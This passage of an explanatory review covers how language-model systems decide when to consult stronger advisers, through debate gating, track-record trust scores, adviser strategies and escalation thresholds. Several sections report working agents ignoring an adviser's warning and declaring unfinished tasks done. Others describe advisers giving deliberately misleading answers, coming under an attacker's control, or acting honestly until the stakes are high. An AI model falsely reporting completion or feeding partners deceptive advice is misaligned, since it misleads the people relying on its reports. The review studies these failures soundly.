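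The threshold also needs tuning, which requires questions with known answers. Eo and colleagues chose among 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 using a formula that gives higher scores for accuracy and for skipping debates. On StrategyQA, lowering the threshold for Llama-3.1 8B by 0.1 reduced the average number of calls from 2.53 to 1.20 and lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 69.9%. *CascadeDebate* (2026), which places small discussions between successively larger models, reports that adjusting thresholds during use raised accuracy by 21% to 52% relative to fixed thresholds.

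### Reading a written self-critique

Asking a model to argue against its own answer might reveal doubts that its confidence score misses, but a simple version of this failed completely in *Statistical Scouting*. Llama 3.1 8B had to give one reason why its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change it. It changed all 127 answers on which its three samples had agreed, including the 66 that were right. The wording of the prompt may have encouraged this, but a signal that is the same for every question can't show when to consult other models.

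In the iMAD system, the model answers with step-by-step reasoning, critiques itself by arguing for another answer, and states its confidence in both. Software then extracts 41 features from the question, the reasoning and the critique, including stated confidence, sentence complexity and counts of words such as "maybe" and "however". A small neural network turns these features into a score between 0 and 1, and a debate starts if the score is below 0.7.

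Fan and colleagues trained the network on one set of medical questions and one set of questions about images, then tested it on six other sets. The table shows results with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Test | One attempt | Debate on every question | iMAD | Tokens per question: one attempt / constant debate / iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical exam) | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 653 / 4,034 / 1,300 |
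| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 764 / 3,348 / 1,010 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 618 / 3,446 / 1,025 |
| OKVQA (images and outside knowledge) | 88.3% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 1,945 / 7,803 / 2,601 |
| VQA-v2 (everyday images) | 77.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 2,245 / 8,796 / 3,489 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 86.0% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 1,720 / 6,777 / 2,893 |

iMAD used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than constant debate and was at least as accurate on five of the six tests. It averaged 86.4%, compared with 82.3% for DOWN. That comparison favours iMAD, because Fan and colleagues fixed DOWN's threshold at 0.8 instead of tuning it for each test.

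The researchers also ran the debates that iMAD skipped, which shows how well its gate selected questions for debate. On MedQA, debating every question would have corrected wrong answers on 11.9% of questions and spoiled right answers on 6.6%. iMAD debated only 13.5% of questions, correcting wrong answers on 7.1% of all questions and spoiling right answers on 1.7%.

On MedQA, debate corrected 88% of the wrong answers that iMAD sent to it, but would have corrected only 31% of those it held back. On GSM8K, the figures were 86% and 30%. The gate therefore picked out errors that debate could correct, although its training labels recorded only whether the first answer was right. Fan and colleagues explain that hesitant errors are easier to correct than coherent but flawed reasoning. iMAD did worse on MMLU, missing about half of the possible corrections. Wrong answers to short factual questions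 there often sounded fluent and confident.

The longer technical report, *iMAD* (2025), tests which parts of the system matter and finds that features of the self-critique were among the most influential. Replacing the self-critique with ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on GSM8K and by 0.9 to 2.4 points on the other tests. The method also worked with GPT-5 nano after the researchers retrained the network on that model's responses. On MedQA, it reached 91.6% accuracy with about 2,200 tokens per question, while debating every question reached 91.3% with about 46,000.

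iMAD's largest gain may owe something to a weak starting point. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only 71.3% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt, while the much smaller Ministral 3 8B solved 90.7% of a sample from the same test in *Statistical Scouting*. If the prompt or the scoring held Gemini back, a better prompt might have recovered some of those answers without any debate.

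## Can an adviser's track record show when to trust it?

An adviser's past answers, if someone has checked them, are better evidence that the adviser is right than the deciding model's low confidence. Low confidence can show that the deciding model is probably wrong, but not that a particular adviser is right.

### Scoring sources by past accuracy

Researchers worked on this problem for other kinds of software long before language models. Programs on an open network may buy services from one another, and some break their agreements. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, describe how one program can estimate the chance that another will keep its next agreement. If the other program has kept m agreements and broken n, its trust score is

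(m + 1) / (m + n + 2)

A program with no record scores 0.5. One that has kept 8 agreements and broken 2 scores 0.75, and one that has kept 80 and broken 20 scores 0.79. TRAVOS also calculates the probability that the true rate of keeping agreements lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, that probability is 58% after the 10 agreements and 99% after the 100. If the probability is too low, the program doing the scoring asks others about their experience.

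TRAVOS also keeps a record of how accurate these other sources are, since they may lie. It checks what happened after a source gave similar opinions in the past, and moves an inaccurate source's opinions towards a neutral 0.5. A rival method ignored any opinion far from the average, which works only if most sources are accurate. In simulations with 20 sources, some or all of which lied, TRAVOS's errors were no larger than the rival's and shrank as it gained experience. When all 20 lied, both methods did worse than assuming 0.5 for every program. TRAVOS can discount a liar's opinions but never reverses them, although reversing them would have revealed the truth in these simulations.

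Teacy and colleagues recommend assessing a program separately for each kind of task, because it may do one well and another badly. The same is true of language models. The table shows three of the six advisers that Feng and colleagues used to test BaRe-Mem, with an overall score for each, weighted by the number of questions.

| Adviser | School mathematics | Questions about a passage | Programming | Overall |
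|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 56.9% | 85.9% | 19.4% | 61.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.3% | 29.8% | 23.1% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 81.4% | 20.1% | 26.6% | 40.3% |

Phi-4-mini has the best overall score of the six advisers. A system with one score per adviser would therefore follow it on every question and get 61.6% right. Following the best adviser in each subject would raise this to 72.6%. A system could do that by keeping a separate score for each subject, but someone has to define the subjects, and advisers have no record in a new one.

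### How BaRe-Mem estimates reliability

BaRe-Mem doesn't need subject labels, because it uses the deciding model's internal representation of each question. For every question, it considers seven answers: one from each of the six advisers and one that the deciding model wrote alone. The deciding model reads each answer together with the question, and the system turns its internal activations into two lists of numbers. One list, ψq, describes the question, and the other, ψc, describes the content of the answer. The answer from source k then gets the score

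wk · ψq + wc · ψc + w0

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each source has its own weights wk, which record the kinds of question it tends to get right. All sources share the weights wc, which pick up signs in the text that an answer is right or wrong. The last term is a constant.

BaRe-Mem learns the weights by Bayesian linear regression. A checked answer has an outcome s of +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, and the system looks for weights that bring the scores close to these outcomes. All weights start at zero, with some uncertainty around them. Let x be the full list of inputs for one answer, m the current estimate of the weights and V the matrix that describes their uncertainty. After each checked answer, the system calculates

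g = Vx / (1 + xᵀVx)

new m = m + g(s − xᵀm)

new V = V − g(Vx)ᵀ

The term s − xᵀm is the outcome minus the score the system predicted. The Kalman gain, g, determines how far the weights move in response. It is large when the system has little evidence about similar answers and shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Finally, the system turns the score into a probability that the answer is right:

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + v))

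Here μ = xᵀm is the predicted score, v = xᵀVx is its uncertainty, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

### One update by hand

With a single adviser and a single kind of question, every quantity becomes an ordinary number. Suppose x is 1 and the weight starts at 0 with an uncertainty of 1. The gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so if the adviser's first answer is right, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5 and the uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.5. The estimated probability that the adviser's next answer will be right is then Φ(0.5/√1.5), or 66%.

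| Adviser's answer | Gain | Weight afterwards | Uncertainty afterwards | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Right | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 59% |

TRAVOS would give this adviser almost the same score, 60%. BaRe-Mem differs in that its estimate for a new question depends on how closely the question resembles the earlier ones. After the two right answers, the estimate is 63% for a question with x = 0.5, which partly resembles them, and stays at 50% for a question with x = 0, which has nothing in common with them.

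The formula for p also pulls the estimates towards 50%. In this simple version, the weight of an adviser that is always wrong approaches −1, so its estimated reliability approaches Φ(−1), or 16%, instead of zero. The estimate for an adviser that is always right levels off at 84%. Feng and colleagues saw this effect in their tests, where the estimates stayed around 20% when nearly all advice was wrong. The distortion does limited harm, because the choice to consult doesn't need exact estimates.

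### Using the estimates

BaRe-Mem uses its estimates to control how much each adviser influences the deciding model. A language model gives every token it reads an attention weight, which determines how strongly that token affects what the model writes. BaRe-Mem multiplies the weights for adviser k's answer by

(pk / pmax)^γ

where pmax is the estimate for the most reliable adviser and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the effect. The model then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. With γ = 1, an adviser with an estimate of 0.4 gets half its usual weight if the best adviser has 0.8.

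This adjustment depends only on how the advisers compare with one another. If all six have the same estimate, each keeps its full weight, whether that estimate is 0.2 or 0.8. BaRe-Mem therefore needs a separate test of whether the group is worth consulting at all. It sets T to the highest estimate among the advisers and κ to the estimate for the model's own answer, then applies the formula for the gain from consulting.

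The system makes this choice after the advisers have answered and the deciding model has processed their answers, so it isn't a gate. It can protect the model from bad advice, but it doesn't save any calls to advisers.

### Results with misleading advice

Feng and colleagues tested six deciding models on nine benchmarks. Most of the models did fairly well on three of these, which covered mathematics, programming and questions about a passage. The other six were harder and covered general knowledge, science, common sense, language and difficult reasoning. The researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of the advisers' answers with misleading ones. The table shows Qwen3-14B's results on the six harder benchmarks.

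| Method | No answers replaced | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Vote among the six advisers | 64.1% | 48.7% | 24.5% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| Debate, two rounds | 69.2% | 66.7% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Plain consultation | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
| Reweighted advice, always consulting | 75.6% | 72.1% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 54.7% |
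| BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted | 90% | 83% | 76% | 61% | 21% |

Feng and colleagues write that plain consultation becomes worse than working alone once more than half the answers are misleading. But in their results, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 both do worse with plain consultation than alone when just a quarter of the answers are replaced with misleading ones.

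When no answers were replaced, most of the gain over plain consultation came from reweighting the advice, which added 5.8 points. The freedom to work alone added only 0.5 more. When nearly all the advice was misleading, reweighting added 4.1 points and the freedom to work alone added another 13.9. That freedom made an even larger difference for Ministral-8B, which scored 58.6% alone, 26.0% when it had to consult with reweighted advice, and 60.6% with the full system.

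On the harder tasks, BaRe-Mem beat working alone for all six models at every level of misleading advice. With no answers replaced, it gained 7.2 to 12.4 points. On the easier tasks, the option to work alone made almost no difference to Qwen3-14B, because plain consultation never lowered the model's accuracy below the 72.9% it reached alone.

### Where the gains may come from

A much simpler rule than BaRe-Mem could produce a large part of the gain from honest advice by sending every BIG-Bench Hard question to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that supplies more than a third of the harder questions. Qwen3-14B alone gets 33.1% of its questions right, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gets 45.6%. On each of the other five benchmarks, Qwen3-14B beats every adviser. The rule would raise Qwen3-14B's overall accuracy to about 71%, achieving roughly half of BaRe-Mem's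 gain. For Phi-4, the rule would give 71.5%, slightly more than the 71.2% with BaRe-Mem. But BaRe-Mem had to learn where the adviser was stronger from a shuffled stream of questions, and a fixed rule would fail if that adviser's answers became misleading.

The misleading answers may also have been easier to recognise than natural mistakes. When the researchers replaced half of every adviser's answers, an adviser's identity gave no clue to which answers were replacements. Yet reweighting raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 9.1 points, more than when no answers were replaced. The weights for answer content can be trained to detect wrong answers from their text, and answers written to mislead may share a style that ordinary errors lack. Because the accuracy figures combine the effects of answer content and advisers' track records, we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the track records.

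Some of the improvement may not come from correct advice. When nearly all the advice on the easier tasks was misleading, a vote among the advisers was right only 9.4% of the time. Qwen3-14B still scored 74.5% with BaRe-Mem, compared with 72.9% alone, while consulting on 85% of questions. The extra attempt, or useful steps in the advisers' wrong answers, could explain the gain.

### How much checking does it need?

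BaRe-Mem can learn only from answers that someone has checked. Feng and colleagues varied the share of questions whose outcomes reached its memory and found clear gains even when that share was below 1%, or about 170 questions. Most of the benefit came well before the system had outcomes for every question. Each checked question can provide outcomes for all seven sources, so 170 questions can supply about 1,190 checked answers.

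A small track record is less useful if its questions aren't typical. Developers can check arithmetic and code automatically, but they may wait months to learn whether a business plan was sound. If the track record includes only easily checked questions, it will contain little evidence of how well the adviser handles the others, which may be the ones where the model most needs advice.

The researchers also used BaRe-Mem to assign work, a form of deferral. A lead model handled 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a test whose questions each break down into several smaller ones. It sent each part to one of seven workers and could try another if it rejected the result. With an exact check of every result, BaRe-Mem completed between 51.9% and 55.0% of the questions, depending on the lead model. This was 9.1 to 11.4 percentage points more than when the lead models chose workers themselves, but only 1.8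 to 4.9 points more than when they used a simple count of each worker's past successes, so a good part of the gain in this test came from keeping any record at all.

Reliable checking mattered at least as much as the choice of worker. Using an exact check instead of the lead model's own judgment of the results raised completion by 11.6 to 14.2 points. Even when the lead model did no checking during the task, the memory received the correct outcomes afterwards.

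### Letting the model judge the record itself

A deciding model could also read its advisers' past answers and judge them for itself. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Epistemic Context Learning* by showing models how their advisers had answered several earlier questions, without marking which answers were right.

Adding this history to the prompt had little effect. In a preliminary test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had two peers, one always right and one always wrong. After training, the model scored 86.5% on a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers swapped the peers' reliability on the final question only, accuracy fell to 81.1%. It should have fallen much further if the model had trusted the historically reliable peer, so the model was mostly judging the peers' current arguments. KAIROS, an earlier benchmark, also showed that models struggle to identify misleading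 peers even when they have a history with those peers.

Epistemic Context Learning therefore splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history and identifies the most reliable peer. In the second, it receives that conclusion, the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the history. For the two smallest models in the main tests, the researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding them for identifying the right peer in the first stage and for answering correctly in the second. When the task was not split, rewarding a model for identifying the right peer lowered its accuracy on the mathematics problems from 73.0% to 62.2% when peers gave answers without reasons, because the model learned to guess the peer from clues in the current answers.

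The main tests used four peers and five earlier questions. In the adversarial version, one peer always argued for the right answer and the other three argued for wrong ones. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro when the peers gave their reasoning. In the last column, the peer that was reliable on the earlier questions is wrong on the new one.

| Deciding model | Alone | Peers, no history | Two stages with history | History misleads |
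|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

A peer's track record helped all five models when it was a good guide, but four of them did worse than they did alone when it wasn't. Gemini 3 Flash would still benefit if the reliable peer failed at random on fewer than about 40% of questions. A peer that chose when to fail could do more damage. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 90 questions, so one answer changes a score by 1.1 percentage points.

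The training mattered less than the two-stage structure on this test. Qwen3-4B scored 90.0% and Qwen3-8B scored 82.2%, both with and without training. On GPQA, which has harder science questions, training raised Qwen3-4B from 57.5% to 70.0% and Qwen3-8B from 47.5% to 52.5%, but the test had only 40 questions.

The method has a weakness on hard subjects, because a model has to know which of a peer's past answers were right, and it may need a peer because it doesn't know the subject. On GPQA, the two small models named the right peer at most 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash did so at least 85% of the time. BaRe-Mem avoids this problem by relying on checked outcomes.

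Telling peers apart is also much easier when one is always right and the others are always wrong. If one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60%, the better one will get more right over five questions about half the time, tie about a quarter of the time and get fewer right the rest of the time. The gains were smaller with ordinary peers in place of the deceptive ones. Compared with reading the peers' reasoning without history, the two-stage method with history raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 78.9% to 84.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 85.6% to 86.7%.

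Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when every peer is wrong on the new question. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 95.0% to 50.0%, well below the 90.0% it scored alone. Showing the model its own independent reasoning alongside the peers' answers raised its score to 70.0%. Models in this test had to read their peers' answers, so they lacked the option of working alone that BaRe-Mem provides.

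### Advisers that change

A company can suddenly update the model behind an adviser, and the adviser's old record may then be misleading. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that TRAVOS assumes stable behaviour and call that assumption unsafe in many cases. BaRe-Mem makes the same assumption. Its estimates depend on the recorded outcomes but not on their order, so a failure yesterday counts no more than one a year ago.

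The one-dimensional example shows how slowly such a record responds. Suppose an adviser gives 100 right answers and then starts getting everything wrong. Its estimated reliability is 84% at the time of the change, 79% after 10 wrong answers and 63% after 50. The estimate returns to 50% only after 100 wrong answers. *BAM* (Nassar, Brennan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general problem with simple Bayesian updating, which adapts slowly when the world changes and can become confident in a wrong value.

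A system can respond faster by letting old evidence fade. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, an earlier system from the same laboratory, multiply the existing record by a decay factor γ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome. (This γ is unrelated to the one that controls attention in BaRe-Mem.) In one dimension, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the update is

new record = γ × old record + outcome

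With γ = 0.9, the record of the adviser in the example turns negative after 7 wrong answers. With γ = 0.99, this takes 49. But a record that forgets quickly also rests on fewer outcomes, so luck affects it more. According to a formula in the Σ-Mem paper, the ratio of signal to noise in a long record is proportional to

√((1 + γ) / (1 − γ))

This makes the ratio about three times as high with γ = 0.99 as with γ = 0.9. The best value of γ depends on how often advisers change, which a developer may not know. In one test where the reliable adviser changed, Σ-Mem raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 46.2% to 71.1%.

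In the BaRe-Mem experiments, the share of misleading answers stayed the same throughout each run, so the results show that the system can learn that its advisers are bad, but not how well it would adapt if good advisers became bad halfway through. A system must also keep checking advisers it has stopped using, or it won't notice if they improve, as Mou and colleagues pointed out for deferral.

A decay factor can't protect a model from an adviser that behaves well until the stakes are high. An adviser that has given 99 honest recommendations has a TRAVOS score of 0.99 when it gives its first harmful one. BaRe-Mem could reduce trust in an adviser specifically on security questions, but only after the adviser has failed on some, and the first failure may do the damage. Robinson and colleagues' harness can also increase trust in such an adviser, but it rates each new recommendation as well. Zhou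 and colleagues warn that models may rely too heavily on peers that were once reliable but have since failed or come under an attacker's control.

### From reliability to a good decision

A model may know how reliable an adviser is and still choose badly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models in 324 simulated collaborations with imperfect partners. In each, a model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or do the work itself. The prompts stated the relevant probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

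GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. These six often detected a change in a partner's reliability but responded with the wrong action. In 32 scenarios where an early test of a partner wasn't worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 such tests in total, 61 of which would have had no value even if they were free.

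Some models also missed chances to learn about an adviser through ordinary work. In one scenario, a model could reserve the shipping routes that two advisers recommended or rely on one adviser alone. Reserving both was slightly cheaper at first but would show only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser would show whether that adviser was right, which lowered the expected cost over all three steps from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 such scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the more informative option every time, Claude Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never.

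Chu and Huang then gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect record would provide, but each model made only one fewer mistake overall. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result in repeated negotiations with a hidden adversary. Agents learned from past games whom to distrust, but without guidance on how to use this knowledge, they did not do significantly better than agents that kept no record of trust. In BaRe-Mem, by contrast, a formula uses the estimates to determine whether to consult, so the model doesn't have to make that decision itself.

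## When should an agent ask during a long task, and who should decide?

A model answering a single question decides once whether to consult another model, but an agent repairing software or handling a customer's complaint may take dozens of steps and could ask for advice before any of them.

Errors build up over a long task because a mistake at one step can spoil everything after it. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, give the example of a game in which one step onto lava can ruin the whole attempt. If a task takes 20 steps, any mistake ends the attempt, and the agent gets each step right 97% of the time, it will finish only 54% of its attempts.

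How much advice helps depends on where the risk lies. Suppose an adviser raises the chance of success at any step to 99.5%, and the agent may ask twice. If all steps are equally risky, the two calls raise the agent's success rate from 54% to 57%. Now suppose that two of the 20 steps are hard, with a 77% chance of success each, and the other 18 have a 99.5% chance each. Without advice, the agent still succeeds 54% of the time. Two calls at random steps raise this to 57%, but two calls at the hard steps raise it to 90%.

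The agent can't know at the start which steps will be hard, but it learns more as it works, for example when a test fails or a search returns nothing. If it waits to ask, it can use this evidence in its request, but by then it may have built a lot of work on a wrong assumption. Late advice can also take more compute, because an adviser that reads the whole history has more to read.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, studied this problem before language models became common. In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor considered a teacher who can give a student only a fixed amount of advice. As Sowietzki and colleagues explain, such work showed that the effect of this advice can depend on when the teacher gives it. The advice was usually meant to speed up the student's learning. An agent whose language model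 doesn't change between tasks can't benefit in this way, so the advice has to help with the current task.

### Anthropic's advisor strategy

In the advisor strategy that Anthropic published in April 2026, the cheaper model judges which decisions are too hard to make alone. It takes those to the advisor, which replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.

For coding, Anthropic suggests more specific instructions. The model should first look around, for example by reading relevant files, and then ask the adviser before it writes anything or commits to an interpretation. It should ask again if errors keep recurring, if it is considering a different approach, or if it believes it has finished. Before that last call, it should save its work in case the session ends while the adviser is replying. Anthropic expects these instructions to lead to two or three calls per task and says the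 first is the most valuable because the model hasn't yet settled on an approach.

The reported gains all come from Anthropic's own tests. With Opus 4.6 as its adviser, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages, and cost 11.9% less per task than it did alone. However, the version with an adviser used Anthropic's suggested coding prompt and, unlike Sonnet alone, could not think at length before responding, so part of the saving may come from less thinking.

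A weaker model gained much more. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its adviser. The test had 1,266 questions, so chance can't explain the difference. Haiku with an adviser cost 85% less per task than Sonnet alone, but its score was 29% lower.

Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes a later test in which Sonnet 5, with Fable 5 as its adviser, came within 10% of Fable 5's score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the price. Sonnet 5 asked for advice roughly once per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. This comparison doesn't show how much the advice helped, because that depends on how well Sonnet 5 does alone.

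Developers can also make each call cheaper by limiting the length of the adviser's output. When Anthropic set a limit of 2,048 tokens per call on a hard reasoning test, the adviser's average output shrank about sevenfold with no detectable loss of quality, although Anthropic tested each setting on only 40 cases.

### A controller that learns when to ask

Sowietzki and colleagues used a separate controller, ARIA, rather than the working model to decide when to consult an adviser. They built ARIA on Magentic-One, a framework in which an orchestrator tells other agents what to do next. ARIA can call the adviser before the orchestrator's next instruction, when a lack of progress triggers a new plan, and just before the system delivers its result.

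At each contact point, ARIA describes the situation using three facts:

- how far the task has got (the first contact point, the second or third, a later one, or the one just before delivery)
- what the latest output shows (nothing yet, clean output or an error)
- whether the adviser has already given advice on this task

These make 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states, none of which depends on the model's confidence in itself. For each state, a table holds one estimated value for consulting and one for staying silent, and ARIA picks the option with the higher value.

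ARIA learns these values from whole attempts at a task. Each attempt earns a return of

Y − κN

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations and κ is the price of each one. (Here κ is a price, not the unaided chance of being right.) Charging a price has a similar effect to setting a budget, since a higher price leads to fewer calls. The researchers set it with the formula

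κ = λ × average cost of one consultation / average cost of consulting at every contact point

With λ at 0.10, a consultation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, had to raise the chance of success by about three percentage points to be worthwhile (0.10 × $0.049/$0.166 ≈ 0.03).

ARIA learns by Monte Carlo control, which averages the returns that followed each choice in each state. Suppose ARIA consults at the second contact point and again just before delivery, and the task succeeds. Its choices at the first two contact points each get a return of 1 − 2κ, or 0.94. Its later choices each get 1 − κ, or 0.97, because the first consultation came before them and isn't deducted from their returns. To try both options, ARIA chose at random 40% of the time at first and 10% of the time later. On SWE-bench Verified, training took about 150 attempts at 50 tasks.

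### How much timing mattered

The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash as the working model and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the adviser, with at most four calls per task. The table shows success rates on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a telecoms company. The cost column is for SWE-bench Verified.

| When the system consults | SWE-bench Verified | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
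|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | $0.23 | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| At the start only | 24.0% | $0.22 | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| When the orchestrator chooses | 29.3% | $0.32 | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| At random | 28.0% | $0.35 | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| At every contact point, up to four calls | 34.0% | $0.43 | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| By fixed rules (start, end and when stuck) | 41.3% | $0.43 | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| When ARIA chooses | 48.0% | $0.44 | 34.7% | 93.3% |
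| Stronger model does the whole task | 62.0% | $0.92 | 51.3% | 98.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, ARIA closed about two thirds of the gap between the two models at less than half the stronger model's cost. Random timing used almost as many calls (2.5 per task, compared with ARIA's 2.8) but had a solve rate 20 points lower, so timing mattered there. On Terminal-Bench, ARIA did no better than the fixed rules and succeeded on only six more of 150 attempts than random timing did.

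Smaller differences mean little, because each score covers only 40 or 50 tasks, attempted three times each. Success on τ²-bench fell from 72.5% to 70.0% with advice at the start, a difference of only three attempts out of 120. ARIA's lead of 6.7 points over the fixed rules on SWE-bench Verified could also be due to chance.

The limit of four calls partly explains why asking at every contact point did so badly on SWE-bench Verified. A system that always asks uses up its calls early, so it may have none left just before delivery, when ARIA made over half of its calls. With a limit of ten, that system solved 54.7% of the tasks, more than ARIA, for about $0.56 per task.

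The best policy therefore depends on how much a solved task is worth. Each extra task solved costs about $0.70 when going from no advice to ARIA, about $1.70 when going from ARIA to always asking, with up to ten calls, and about $5 when going from there to having the stronger model do everything. A company that loses $50 whenever a repair fails should use the stronger model. But more advice doesn't always help. On τ²-bench, raising the limit to ten calls lowered the success rate.

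An agent can also underuse its adviser if the penalty for asking is too high. When the researchers raised this penalty, λ, from 0.10 to 0.50, ARIA asked 1.6 times per task instead of 2.8, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 48.0% to 29.3%. They calculated the new policy from the original training attempts, so fresh training with the higher penalty might have produced a better one.

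Choosing a model before the work started was less effective. RouteLLM solved 30.0% of the SWE-bench tasks for $0.50 each. AutoMix, a cascade, solved 52.0%, but at $1.19 per task it cost more than using the stronger model for everything.

### When the agent ignores the advice

Without an adviser, 86% of failures on SWE-bench Verified were mainly due to poor checking, such as declaring a task finished when it wasn't. Under ARIA, poor checking was the main cause of only 34% of failures, while ignored advice was the main cause of 58%. The number of failures mainly due to ignored advice was also higher under ARIA, at roughly 45 compared with 17 with random timing.

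The timing of the calls is one possible explanation. ARIA often asked for advice just before the working model delivered its result, when the adviser could catch a mistake it had missed. But this was also when the working model ignored advice most often, 36% to 40% of the time, because it already had a finished result and following the advice meant more work. In the conformity experiments, a model could accept advice just by writing a different letter. On τ²-bench, where ARIA made 82% of its calls in the middle of the task, the working model ignored less than 7% of the advice.

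A language model from the adviser's own family sorted the failures into these categories. People checked 40 of the failures and agreed with the model's main label in 35 cases, but in only seven of the ten from ARIA. They also looked at attempts in which the adviser's last message had warned that the work was off track. Each time, the working model received the warning, made no correction, and declared the task done.

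Following the advice wouldn't have made all of these attempts succeed. If it had, the success rate would have been about 78%, well above the 62.0% that the stronger model achieves on its own.

### Handing over single actions

A system can avoid the problem of ignored advice by letting the stronger model choose the next action. In ReDAct, a smaller model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If the probabilities of the tokens in that action suggest too much uncertainty, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The smaller model then continues from the resulting situation.

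Piatrashyn and colleagues found that uncertainty about the proposed action was a better sign of a mistake than uncertainty in the reasoning before it. They had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps by a Qwen model as right or wrong. They measured uncertainty by how widely the Qwen model spread its probability over possible tokens. This measure separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71 when applied to the action and 0.60 when applied to the reasoning.

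The system handed over about 15% of decisions to the larger model and matched that model's success rate. But handing over steps at random worked almost as well. The table shows results with GPT-5.2 as the larger model. The uncertainty score is perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probabilities to the tokens it generated.

| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld (household tasks, 400 attempts) | MiniGrid (grid mazes, 200 attempts) |
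|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.2 on random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2 on uncertain steps | 80.8% | 95.0% |

Random timing produced most of the gain in both tests, and the remaining difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. ARIA's results on software repair were very different. One possible reason is that many of the Qwen model's mistakes were loops, such as returning to the same room repeatedly. A single action from a different model might break a loop at almost any moment, whereas correcting a wrong software repair requires noticing the particular mistake.

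### Can a model learn when to ask?

An agent can decide badly whether to ask because it misjudges its chance of success or how high that chance should be for it to act without asking. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) separated these two problems in eight models. The models predicted things such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals, then either acted on each prediction or passed the decision to a person. The earlier rule for deferral still applies, with the person treated as an expert who is always right. If a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

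The researchers put an accuracy figure in the prompt so that the models wouldn't have to estimate their own accuracy. The models still behaved as if they had very different thresholds for escalating. With no costs stated, GPT-5-mini's estimated threshold was 53% and GPT-5-nano's was 91%. Llama 3.3 70B's was above 100%, so it tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was very high. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones. When the researchers left out the accuracy figure and inferred the models' own estimates from how often they escalated, the models were overconfident in 66% of cases.

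The researchers then tried to make the models' choices follow the 75% threshold. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating when the prompt included the accuracy figure.

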